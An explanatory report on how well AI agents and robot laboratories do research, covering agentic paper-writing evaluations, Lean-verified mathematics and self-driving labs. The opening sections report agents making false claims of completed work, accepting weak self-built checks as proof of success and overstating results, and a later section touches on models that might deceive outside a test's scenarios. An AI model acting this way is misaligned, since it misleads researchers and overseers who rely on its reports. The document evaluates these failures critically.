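Opus 4.8's poor record here is surprising after its good conduct in the shadow evaluations. The integrity check was broader and counted any mismatch between a paper and its code, even one that benefited nobody. But nine false claims of completed work are hard to dismiss as technicalities. In the shadow evaluations, the explicit instruction to double-check subagents may have done a lot to keep invented results out of the final papers.

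GPT-6 Astra judged the papers, including its own. To test its verdicts, scientists reviewed papers by three other models, and the verdicts matched theirs on all 41 points about whether a paper had met its goal. Since all of these papers failed, the test does not show that GPT-6 Astra would correctly identify a success.

Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 runs. In 58 of them, the agent accepted a weak check as proof that its work was complete or satisfactory. Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four variants at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. It then built a completion checker from the program's schedule instead of the original plan. The checker reported that all 41 runs had finished, and the four missing experiments went unnoticed.

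In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement and wrote up the shortfall instead of fixing it. GPT-5.6 Sol made substantial attempts to improve one method, but the method still missed its efficiency target and did worse than the existing one on all three new materials. The agent acknowledged this and wrote the paper anyway, without the deadline that might make doing so reasonable for a human scientist.

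### Where other attempts broke down

Earlier systems often failed before anyone could assess their judgement about research directions. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four projects at the research group Lossfunk. A pipeline of six agents, mostly running Gemini 2.5 Pro, planned and evaluated the research, and Claude Code wrote and ran the programs. People chose the four ideas after asking for comments from researchers who had written related papers.

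| Project | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination between unfamiliar game-playing agents | Failed during execution | The agent wrote a simplified prototype and kept returning to an outdated software library |
| Planning in unpredictable environments | Failed at evaluation | The agent replaced the proposed method with a simpler one, and the test was too easy to tell it from the baseline |
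| Training a model on the meaning of images instead of their pixels | Failed at evaluation | The baseline scored under a tenth of its published result, but the agent declared success |
| Detecting attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards | Completed | The method did not work, and a paper explaining why was accepted at Agents4Science |

The planning project shows how a practical difficulty can change what an experiment tests. Training completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour. Claude Code treated the delay as an error to fix and rewrote the program around a more familiar method. The evaluating agent detected that the method no longer matched its name, but by then the experiment no longer tested the original idea.

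People ended most of the failed experiments, though the pipeline had an agent to decide what to revise. In the successful project, a person also had to point out unusable output that the evaluating agent had missed. Trehan and Chopra ran too few projects, and changed too much between them, to show which of their remedies helped.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tests a similar process under more controlled conditions. It took five prominent papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method, leaving the data, the scoring code and the older methods for comparison. An agent running GPT-5 had to invent a method that beat the older ones. It made three attempts at each problem, each limited to 12 hours and $10 of model use.

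Only 1 of the 15 attempts beat the best older method, and on average the agent completed 26.5% of the smaller tasks that made up each problem. The one success, on explaining predictions about time series, scored 0.589 on one measure, ahead of 0.463 for the original paper's method, but it scored below the older method on a second measure. Giving the best attempt at each problem another 12 hours and $10 did not help.

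Garikaparthi and colleagues then tested whether the agent lacked good ideas or the ability to carry them out. They told it the core idea of the missing method but not how to implement it. The agent generally understood the idea but still did not beat the older methods. On one problem, it was supposed to train a generator to produce synthetic experience for a learning program, but the generator never produced any. The program scored 71, compared with about 4,100 in the original paper.

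According to the survey by Kirgis and colleagues, EXP-Bench tests whether agents can complete experiments from 51 published AI papers, and assesses their design, implementation, execution and analysis step by step against the original procedure. This comparison can locate an error precisely, but only in experiments that people have already decided are worth running.

ResearchGym's hint test suggests that execution is the main obstacle, while the shadow evaluations point to judgement. They probably differ because Opus 4.8 was a newer model with 300 times the budget. Once an agent can get its experiments to run, its choice of experiments matters more. In both studies, however, agents committed early to one approach. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs on one ResearchGym problem and found the same basic method every time, under different names.

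## Working on problems whose answers a machine can check

The agents in the shadow evaluations had no mechanical test of whether their papers were good, but some research problems do have such a test. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, and a fixed test can show whether a newly trained model beats an old one. With a verifier, a system can make many attempts, hundreds of them bad, and keep only the ones that pass.

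### How a verifier changes the search

Suppose a system has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If it makes 300 attempts, on average three of them will be right.

The system still has to find the three correct answers among the 300. A verifier that never accepts a wrong answer rejects the other 297. A referee that accepts only 5% of wrong answers would let through about 15, so most of the answers it approved would be wrong. Automated reviewers such as The AI Scientist's can be far more lenient.

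More attempts help only if the model has some chance of success on each one. If it never produces the necessary idea, the verifier will reject every attempt, however long the search runs.

### A proof checker

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* that Lean's main attraction is Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already verified. When someone submits a proof, a small core program called the kernel checks whether every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems. If a step fails, Lean reports an error, which an agent can use to revise the proof.

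A person who has not finished a proof can write "sorry" in place of the missing part. A project called *unsorry* queues these gaps for agents to fill. An agent claims a gap, attempts a proof and checks it against the kernel. If the proof passes, the agent merges it into a shared library, where later agents can build on it. Failed attempts use computing time but never enter the library.

The kernel can have faults too. A post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), mentions a soundness bug in Lean, meaning one that lets it accept an invalid proof. But the post's first concern is whether the Lean statement matches the theorem people have in mind.

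Its example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless Lean version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, but no valid proof of it can exist.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would be true only because no number meets the conditions, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

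### A numerical score

Other problems have a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. One example is fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A short program can check that no circles overlap and then calculate the sum. The system keeps the best arrangements, asks a language model to improve the code that produced them, scores the results and repeats.

This kind of score shows that one arrangement is better than another, but not that it is the best possible. A proof checker can confirm that the problem is solved.

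Scores in machine learning are less dependable because they contain random variation. Suppose a system tries 100 methods that are all equally good, and chance moves each score by about one percentage point (one standard deviation). The highest-scoring method will look about 2.5 points better than it is. A retest would reveal this only if it used data the system had kept out of the search.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

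The largest demonstration so far came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, one for each problem on which the model made progress. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

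*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems the model received. This rate is excellent for major open problems, provided that someone can tell the solutions from the failures.

The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about the same, each problem with progress cost $1,100 to $11,000, including failures.

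Some of the results are major. One paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Another concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that no zeros have a real part above 7/8, the first time anyone had ruled out zeros in a whole strip. The proof took more than the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues suspect that it needed far more computing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic has since proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a much stronger result.

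OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with Lean code. By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other papers. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for mathematics at this level.

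The papers build on one another, so an error in one can spread to others. For example, the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release.

About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI did not explain the procedure, though the model plausibly used Lean to filter its attempts. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, asks whether the model produced each proof in one go and Lean checked it afterwards, or whether the model revised it in response to Lean's feedback. He also notes that success in a field with a verifier may be weak evidence of how well a model would do in fields without one.

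OpenAI's earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, says that the model first found the arguments, people then prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model formalised each argument in Lean as a final check. Finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 in computing at the company's usual prices for a released model.

Without a formal proof, specialists have to check the answer. After OpenAI attempted ten research-level problems in February, its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review".

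### What Lean left to people

Mathematicians had already posed most of the model's problems, and in many cases had spent decades finding out which approaches fail. Stating such problems in Lean is a separate job, which contributors to the public collection *Formal Conjectures* do for open questions from textbooks, papers and problem lists.

This can take a lot of work. Xena describes a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib because the library does not yet contain the necessary definitions.

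The same difficulty affects a theorem that lists all the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetries. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof, but the statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

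In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that a poorly run effort to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage. One obvious risk is a wrong definition in a shared library, because every theorem that used it would mean something different from what readers thought.

A correct Lean proof may cover less than the paper does. Xena estimates that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4.

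A more recent result has a similar gap. In December 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also be smoothly equivalent to it. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The accompanying papers go further and say that infinitely many exist.

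Someone also has to run the check. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, it asked Buzzard to look at it. His own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claims about the work until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

For many of the October papers, nobody had finished these checks by mid-November, though Buzzard had no reason to think any would fail. A reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" should find out which theorem the code states, who compared it with the paper, and whether anyone outside the company has compiled it.

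### Guided work on an algorithm and a code

People played a larger part in a result from November 2026. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, 2026) describes a way to find a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The number of steps it takes is proportional to the number of links. An algorithm that makes random choices had reached this speed in 1995, but doing it without randomness had remained an open problem.

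The three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They verified, simplified and clarified the argument. Someone has to follow the proof or formalise it, because running the algorithm on any number of examples cannot show that it is fast on every possible network.

In the spanning-tree paper, AI supplied the creative part, which reverses a common expectation of how people and AI will work together. Willison (2026) quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* article on the mathematician Terence Tao, who expects large collaborations with "humans claiming the creative parts" and AI doing most of the technical work. The spanning-tree paper does not show how the result would have fared without its human authors, but their simplified version should be easier for other computer scientists to check and use.

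A second guided case comes from cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack while working with one researcher. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of model use. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published.

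The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would cut the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴.

A machine can only partly check attacks like this. A program can easily test whether a forged signature passes, and researchers can try an attack on a smaller version of a scheme. At full size, even a greatly improved attack may need too much computation to run, so experts have to judge the mathematical estimate of how much it would need. HAWK's quick withdrawal is good evidence that the weakness was real. We can learn less from the case about what the model could have done alone, since a researcher worked with it throughout.

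### Alignment failures with a measurement

Some research on AI safety can also be scored by a machine. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents tried to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The measured failure rates fell, and the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

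This contrasts with the *TASTE* test of AI safety proposals, in which most models did about as well as guessing when choosing between proposals. An agent that can measure a failure can try several ideas instead of having to predict which one will work.

However, these ten behaviours were "well-characterized", as the title says. Someone had already decided that they were problems and found a way to measure them. A lower score could mean that the behaviour has gone, or only that it has become rare in the situations the measurement covers. For example, a model could learn not to deceive in the test's scenarios and still deceive elsewhere. The study used small models, so its methods would need testing again on large ones.

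### A score that did not lead to a discovery

AI systems may make little progress on a problem even when a machine can score their answers. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. The two main models had not seen the human method, and they had thousands of dollars for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

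Suppose the older method scored 60 on some scale and the human method scored 80. GPT-5.6 Sol's method would score 63 and Claude Fable 5's would score 60.4. Both would count as improvements on the older method, but neither would come close to the human one.

One likely reason is that testing a training method means training a model, which takes much more computing time than a failed proof attempt, so the same budget allows far fewer attempts. Another possibility is that the models never produced the right kind of idea. The ResearchGym agents, which also had a score to aim for, kept returning to the same basic method.

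Two newer models did better in Epoch's test but still did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results reflect both memory and invention. Epoch's results do not contradict *TasteVal*, in which Claude Opus 5.5 reached given scores with less computing than human experts. That model is newer, and getting good results on a set problem is a different task from inventing a method to match a recent advance.

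The two main models' write-ups also overstated their results, although the scores were available to them. The score measured the training method, not the accuracy of the write-up. A registry of the numbers the code produced could catch an invented figure but would not catch an exaggerated description of a real one.

### Importance and understanding

Lean checks a proof the same way whether the theorem is trivial or famous, so it can't be used to rank problems by importance. According to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI sorts the open problems in its benchmark into tiers of importance based on the opinions of mathematicians, mainly those on its editorial board.

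OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck sees a related weakness in the models. He told The Washington Post (2026) that a mathematician usually works on a problem as part of a larger programme, whereas "these models don't have broader agendas". He said this in June, before the October release, but giving a model 4,000 separate problems does not test whether it has a broader agenda.

A verified proof can also be very hard to learn from. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for most of her career when OpenAI posted its proof, which has a Lean certificate. Her husband, Aaronson, quotes her first reactions in *Shtetl-Optimized*. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and its citations often irrelevant. She had to ask another OpenAI model what one central construction achieved, and it pieced the answer together from claims all over the paper.

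In an update to the same post, *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson argues that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them to do many new things. He adds that AI models might be able to do that too, if people are happy to leave the understanding to them as well. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on the major results and to improve the exposition of future papers.

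Moshkovitz still thought there might be another proof of the conjecture, based on a more natural construction. The Lean certificate could not show whether one exists.

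## Robot scientists from Adam and Eve to the self-driving laboratory

A machine's failed attempt at a proof or program uses only computing time. In a biology or chemistry laboratory, each attempt also uses up materials and may take days, so a machine that runs its own experiments has to choose them carefully. King credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues with being the first to give an AI system direct control of laboratory equipment, in 1990. King's group later built two robots, Adam and Eve, that also decided which experiments to run.

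### Adam and the missing genes

Adam's job was to find the genes for certain enzymes in yeast. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Biologists were confident that yeast contains these enzymes because the reactions take place, but nobody knew which genes carry the instructions for making them.

People gave Adam a model of yeast metabolism written as logical statements, along with access to a database of genes from many organisms. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010) describe the cycle in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*:

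1. Adam lists the enzymes in the model that have no known gene.
2. For each one, it looks up the genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms.
3. It searches the yeast genome for genes with a similar sequence. Each match gives a hypothesis that pairs one yeast gene with one enzyme.
4. From the model, it works out which nutrients should affect the growth of yeast that lacks the gene.
5. Robot arms and liquid handlers combine yeast strains and nutrients in small wells.
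6. Instruments repeatedly measure how cloudy each well is, which shows how much yeast has grown. An experiment typically runs for four days.
7. Software extracts the growth rate and the delay before growth begins. A statistical method called random forests then compares the repeated trials, and Adam uses the result to confirm or reject the hypothesis and update the model.

One of Adam's hypotheses was that the gene YIL033C encodes glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. If so, yeast without the gene should respond unusually to particular nutrients, and Adam tested 11 of these nutrients.

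In each test, Adam grew normal yeast and yeast lacking the gene, both with and without the nutrient. Suppose the normal yeast scores 100 for growth either way, while the altered yeast scores 80 without the nutrient and 95 with it. The nutrient then helps only the altered yeast, which suggests that it makes up for the missing gene. If Adam had grown only the altered yeast, it could not have ruled out that the nutrient helps all yeast.

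Adam's measurements supported the glutaminase hypothesis, but Sparkes and colleagues consider the conclusion an error. The gene also helps regulate metabolism through a kinase, a type of protein, and this could explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model did not include kinases, so more experiments of the same kind would not have revealed the mistake. The gene may have both functions.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12. The researchers verified three of the 12 with manual experiments, and a detailed literature search found evidence for six more. The other three rested on Adam's experiments alone.

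King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment. This seems fair, since nobody told Adam which gene to pair with which enzyme, though people had chosen the problem and the form of every hypothesis. In its earlier work, Adam had only rediscovered known links between genes and enzymes. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* explains that Adam chose experiments in that work to minimise the total cost of finding the right genes.

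Once running, Adam could start as many as 1,000 experiments a day, and people only had to maintain the equipment and restock yeast strains and supplies. It also kept unusually full records. According to *The Automation of Science*, the 2009 paper on the project, the formal description of Adam's research has more than 10,000 linked parts. Such records let other scientists trace how Adam reached its conclusions, including any wrong ones.

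### Eve and the search for malaria drugs

Eve looks for drugs. Drug screens usually test every compound in a large collection, although very few will work. Eve starts by testing a random part of the collection and then retests the promising compounds at several doses. It uses the results to build a statistical model that predicts a compound's activity from its chemical structure. It then chooses the next compounds to test, favouring those with high predicted activity and those whose activity is most uncertain.

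People designed the tests, using a method described in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015). For malaria, they targeted the enzyme DHFR. They replaced yeast's own DHFR gene with the malaria parasite's version in some strains and with the human version in another. A promising drug stops the strains with the parasite gene from growing, but not the strain with the human gene. Each test took about one person-month to build and cost about $15,000.

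Eve's best-known result concerns TNP-470, a compound that other researchers had investigated as a cancer drug. Eve's yeast tests indicated that it blocks the enzyme DHFR in *Plasmodium vivax*, one of the parasites that cause malaria. The scientists then tested the compound directly on the parasite and human versions of the enzyme. Halving the activity of the parasite's enzyme took 0.16 micromolar, while halving that of the human enzyme took more than 165 micromolar, about 1,000 times as much.

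Researchers already knew that TNP-470 could slow the growth of another malaria parasite, and that it reduced infection in mice by acting on a different enzyme. Eve found a second target. Williams and colleagues argue that this should make resistance less likely, because the parasite would have to change both enzymes at once. The enzyme tests cannot show whether the drug would help patients.

The TNP-470 result came from Eve's ordinary screening mode, which tests every compound, so it is also not evidence that Eve's method of choosing compounds works. The team considered its collection of about 1,600 existing drugs too small for selective testing.

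The evidence for selective testing comes mostly from a simulation. The team ran the real loop for three rounds, with 96 selected compounds in each, but a proper cost comparison would have needed thousands of rounds, so they used recorded results from earlier tests of about 14,400 compounds. The selection software chose compounds without access to their results, then retrieved those results from the records.

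Williams and colleagues calculated the benefit as the money saved by not testing some compounds, minus the value of any hits missed and the cost of the extra selection rounds. Suppose a test costs $1 and Eve stops after testing 6,000 of the 14,400 compounds, saving $8,400. If it misses ten hits worth $300 each and the selection rounds cost $2,000, the benefit is $3,400.

In one simulated malaria screen, the cheapest policy was to test between a third and a half of the collection. Selective testing saved money at most of the prices tried, and the savings grew with the size of the collection. It would still only modestly reduce the total cost of a new drug, because later stages of development cost much more than early screening.

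### Bayesian optimisation

Eve chooses compounds using a form of Bayesian optimisation, the method behind most self-driving laboratories. It suits problems where each experiment is expensive and there are too many possibilities to try them all.

The method needs a surrogate model, which predicts the results of experiments that nobody has run and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The uncertainty is smaller for experiments closer to those the laboratory has already done. A common surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar experiments tend to give similar results.

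An acquisition function then turns each prediction and its uncertainty into a score, and the laboratory runs the experiment with the highest score. A simple version is

score = predicted result + k × uncertainty

where k sets how much the search favours the unknown. Suppose a laboratory wants the mixture that produces the most hydrogen, and k is 1. Mixture C resembles B, while A is very different from both.

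| Mixture | Prediction | Uncertainty | Score | Score after testing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 12 | Tested: 6 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 10 | 6.8 |

The laboratory tests B because it might turn out much better than predicted. The result is disappointing, 2 units below the prediction. If the surrogate gives B and C a correlation of 0.8, and both have the same uncertainty, it lowers the prediction for C by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, to 4.4. The uncertainty about C falls from 4 to 4 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 2.4, so its new score is 6.8. The result for B reveals nothing about A, which keeps its score of 11 and becomes the next experiment. (The calculation ignores measurement error.)

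The choice of k can change the order of the search. With k at 0.5, A would have scored 10.5 and B 10, so the laboratory would have tested A first. People usually also choose the list of ingredients, and the search cannot find a better mixture that uses an ingredient they left out.

### The mobile robot chemist

A team at the University of Liverpool gave this method to a robot that could move around an ordinary laboratory. The robot searched for mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone, Gusev and colleagues, 2020) reported that the robot ran 688 experiments in eight days. The best mixtures were six times as active as the ones it started with.

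Andrew Cooper, who led the work, described in LabOnline's *Robot chemist discovers a new catalyst* how the robot weighed the solid catalyst, added liquids, shone light on the samples and measured the hydrogen. The search software used the results to choose the next batch. The robot worked for 172 of the 192 hours and averaged four experiments an hour.

A robot can work alone for days only if each manipulation has a very low failure rate, according to a team member quoted by LabOnline. Even if one manipulation in a thousand failed, the chance of completing a thousand without a failure would be about 37%.

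The scientists had fixed the goal and a search space of ten variables in advance. Even with only five possible settings per variable, that space would contain nearly 10 million combinations, and 688 experiments would cover about 0.007% of them.

The search improved sixfold on its starting mixtures, but this doesn't establish how well a chemist or a random search would have done with the same 688 experiments. Other laboratories have used similar loops to design proteins and catalysts, and A-Lab has used one to make inorganic materials.

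### Language models in the laboratory

A Bayesian optimiser needs people to describe the search in numbers beforehand, whereas a language model can start from a written request, read an instrument's manual and write the code to run it. Boiko and colleagues showed this in 2023 with Coscientist (unrelated to Google's Co-Scientist), which connected GPT-4 to literature search, equipment documentation, a program for running code and automated laboratory equipment.

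ChemCrow, another early system, gave a language model 18 chemistry tools and carried out selected syntheses within a workflow designed by experts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that such systems can close parts of the experimental loop with a limited set of equipment. King adds that errors matter more in the laboratory than in a chat window, because a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or put people at risk.

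*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes a study, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, that tested AI agents on designing experiments, operating equipment and analysing results. How well a model answered questions about the field did not reliably predict how well it did in the laboratory.

One response is to let agents learn from their own laboratory runs. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes an agent that checks the current state of the laboratory as it works and draws lessons from past runs, without retraining the underlying model. Its developers tried it in a real laboratory and consider it a step towards automated discovery.

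### GPT-5 and the robotic laboratory at Ginkgo

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tested a language model at a much larger scale, using GPT-5 to design recipes for making protein without living cells. The method combines DNA for the protein with lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria) and other ingredients. People set the goal of making a green fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram.

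Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the process in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed plates of 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each. Software checked that the laboratory could carry out each design. Robots at Ginkgo's Boston site made the mixtures, usually left them to react for 20 hours, and measured the protein. GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote notebook entries and designed the next round. The six rounds took six months and tested almost 30,000 different mixtures on 480 plates.

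The cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the best published recipe, which cost $698. It produced 3.04 grams per litre, compared with 2.39 for the published one.

Smith and colleagues say that human work in the laboratory was "primarily limited" to preparing, loading and unloading supplies. Their detailed account shows a larger role:

- Ginkgo staff wrote the instructions that ran the instruments.
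- Early results varied too much between copies of the same mixture, so people changed several of the stock solutions.
- GPT-5 suggested more than 20 new ingredients, and people bought the ones they could find.
- After the third round, people improved the lysate and switched to a different DNA design.
- They then gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the $698 recipe.

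Results improved sharply in the fourth round, but the team had made these last changes together, so it is unclear how much each one contributed.

People also set the amounts of the two most expensive ingredients. Lysate and DNA account for over 90% of the cost of the published recipe, which uses 30% lysate and 8.7 nanomolar DNA. The laboratory's standard protocol used 25% lysate and 5 nanomolar DNA. Using these smaller amounts in the published recipe would have cut its cost to about $560 per gram if the yield had stayed the same, and that reduction is half of the total saving. GPT-5 deserves some of the credit for this half because it had to find mixtures that worked well with less lysate and DNA.

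There is good evidence that GPT-5's suggestions were useful. Before anyone gave it the published recipe, the model had proposed several of that recipe's central ingredients, including ribose and potassium phosphate. But the team took the $698 figure from the other group's paper and did not make that group's recipe alongside its own. The team also did not do a parallel run in which a scientist or an ordinary Bayesian optimiser chose the mixtures.

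The robots screened the mixtures in plates with tiny wells, but the $422 figure comes from small tubes that people filled by hand. In the plates, the same recipe produced only 0.29 grams per litre, probably because the mixture gets less oxygen there. One of the top recipes also did not work for every protein. When the team tried it on 12 other proteins, a standard gel test detected six of them and a more sensitive test detected nine.

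Only 2 of the 480 plates had serious design errors. In one, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, leaving only glucose and ribose in every well. The error count was low in large part because software checked the designs. The team had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as needed because some would fail the check.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science and that autonomous laboratories remove it. The project's speed is consistent with this, but people also made important improvements between rounds.

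### Who did what

*Embodied Science Agents* (2026) defines self-driving laboratories as systems that can form hypotheses, design and run experiments, and repeat the cycle "without human intervention". In practice, people have set the limits of the search and kept the equipment running.

| System | Who set the goal | Who limited the search | Who maintained the equipment | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
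| Adam | King's group | The group, through the yeast model and the form of the hypotheses | People, who also restocked supplies | Adam's statistics; scientists checked some conclusions by hand and in the literature |
| Eve | Williams and colleagues | The team, through the yeast tests and compound collections | People, who also ran some programs between steps | Eve retested hits; scientists tested TNP-470 on the enzymes |
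| Liverpool robot | The Liverpool team | The team, through ten variables | The team | Instruments measured hydrogen; scientists interpreted the findings |
| Coscientist | The person making the request | The available tools and equipment | Laboratory staff | Instruments, with experts for comparison |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | OpenAI and Ginkgo | Staff, through the protocol, the ingredient list and the checking software | Ginkgo staff | Instruments measured protein; GPT-5 analysed it; people retested the best recipes |

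### A trial of chemists, an algorithm and teams

In all of these systems, the machine chose the individual experiments. Chemists at the University of Glasgow tested whether involving a person in that choice helps (Duros, Grizou and colleagues, 2019, *Intuition-Enabled Machine Learning Beats the Competition*). The task was to learn which combinations of chemicals produce crystals of a large molybdenum compound.

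Every run began with the same data and added 100 experiments in batches of ten. A chemist chose the experiments in some runs, and an algorithm chose them in others. In the team runs, the algorithm suggested 20 experiments for each batch and a chemist picked ten. The researchers then trained a model on the data from each run and measured how often it correctly predicted whether crystals would form.

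| Who chose the experiments | Runs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting data only) | – | 66.5% |
| Chemist | 2 | 66.3% |
| Algorithm | 2 | 71.8% |
| Chemist and algorithm | 3 | 75.6% |

The teams made about 38 more correct predictions than the algorithm, out of 989, and found crystals across a wider range of conditions. The chemists knew, for instance, that too much of one ingredient would spoil the reaction, while the algorithm had no chemical knowledge.

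The chemists working alone added 100 experiments without improving the predictions. One explored almost as poorly as a random search. In the group's earlier trial, *Human versus Robots in the Discovery and Crystallization of Gigantic Polyoxometalates*, the algorithm had also beaten the chemists, by 82.4% to 77.1%, and the two chemists had followed noticeably different strategies. The teams may have done well because the algorithm's shortlist kept the chemists from searching too narrowly.

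Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in the US have tried a lighter form of guidance. ORNL's *New system combines human, artificial intelligence to improve experimentation* describes software that shows researchers early observations during an experiment. The researchers vote on the data, and their votes steer what the software looks for next.

The Glasgow result is promising, but two or three runs per method are too few to establish the size of the benefit. The trial also had no control runs that used a random ten of the algorithm's 20 suggestions. Without them, it is hard to tell how much of the teams' lead came from the chemists' judgement and how much from the longer list.

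## Letting a laboratory identify what it has made

The robots in the last section took fairly simple measurements, such as how much yeast had grown or how much hydrogen a mixture gave off. A laboratory that tries to make new solids also has to identify what it has made. At the A-Lab, which the University of California, Berkeley, runs with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, software did most of this work. In November 2023 the A-Lab's developers reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists concluded that none of them was new, and in January 2026 *Nature* published a correction.

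### From a prediction to a powder

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) chose targets for the A-Lab from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures. They looked for compounds that should be stable or very nearly stable but were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of structures that chemists have reported. They dropped compounds that contained radioactive, toxic or very rare elements and those that would react with air. They then picked 58 of the remaining compounds whose ingredients were easy to get.

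A language-processing model trained on 33,343 published procedures then suggested up to five recipes for each target, based on similar compounds that chemists had already made. For a magnesium nickel phosphate, for example, it found a barium magnesium phosphate and swapped the barium ingredient for nickel oxide. A second model chose the temperature.

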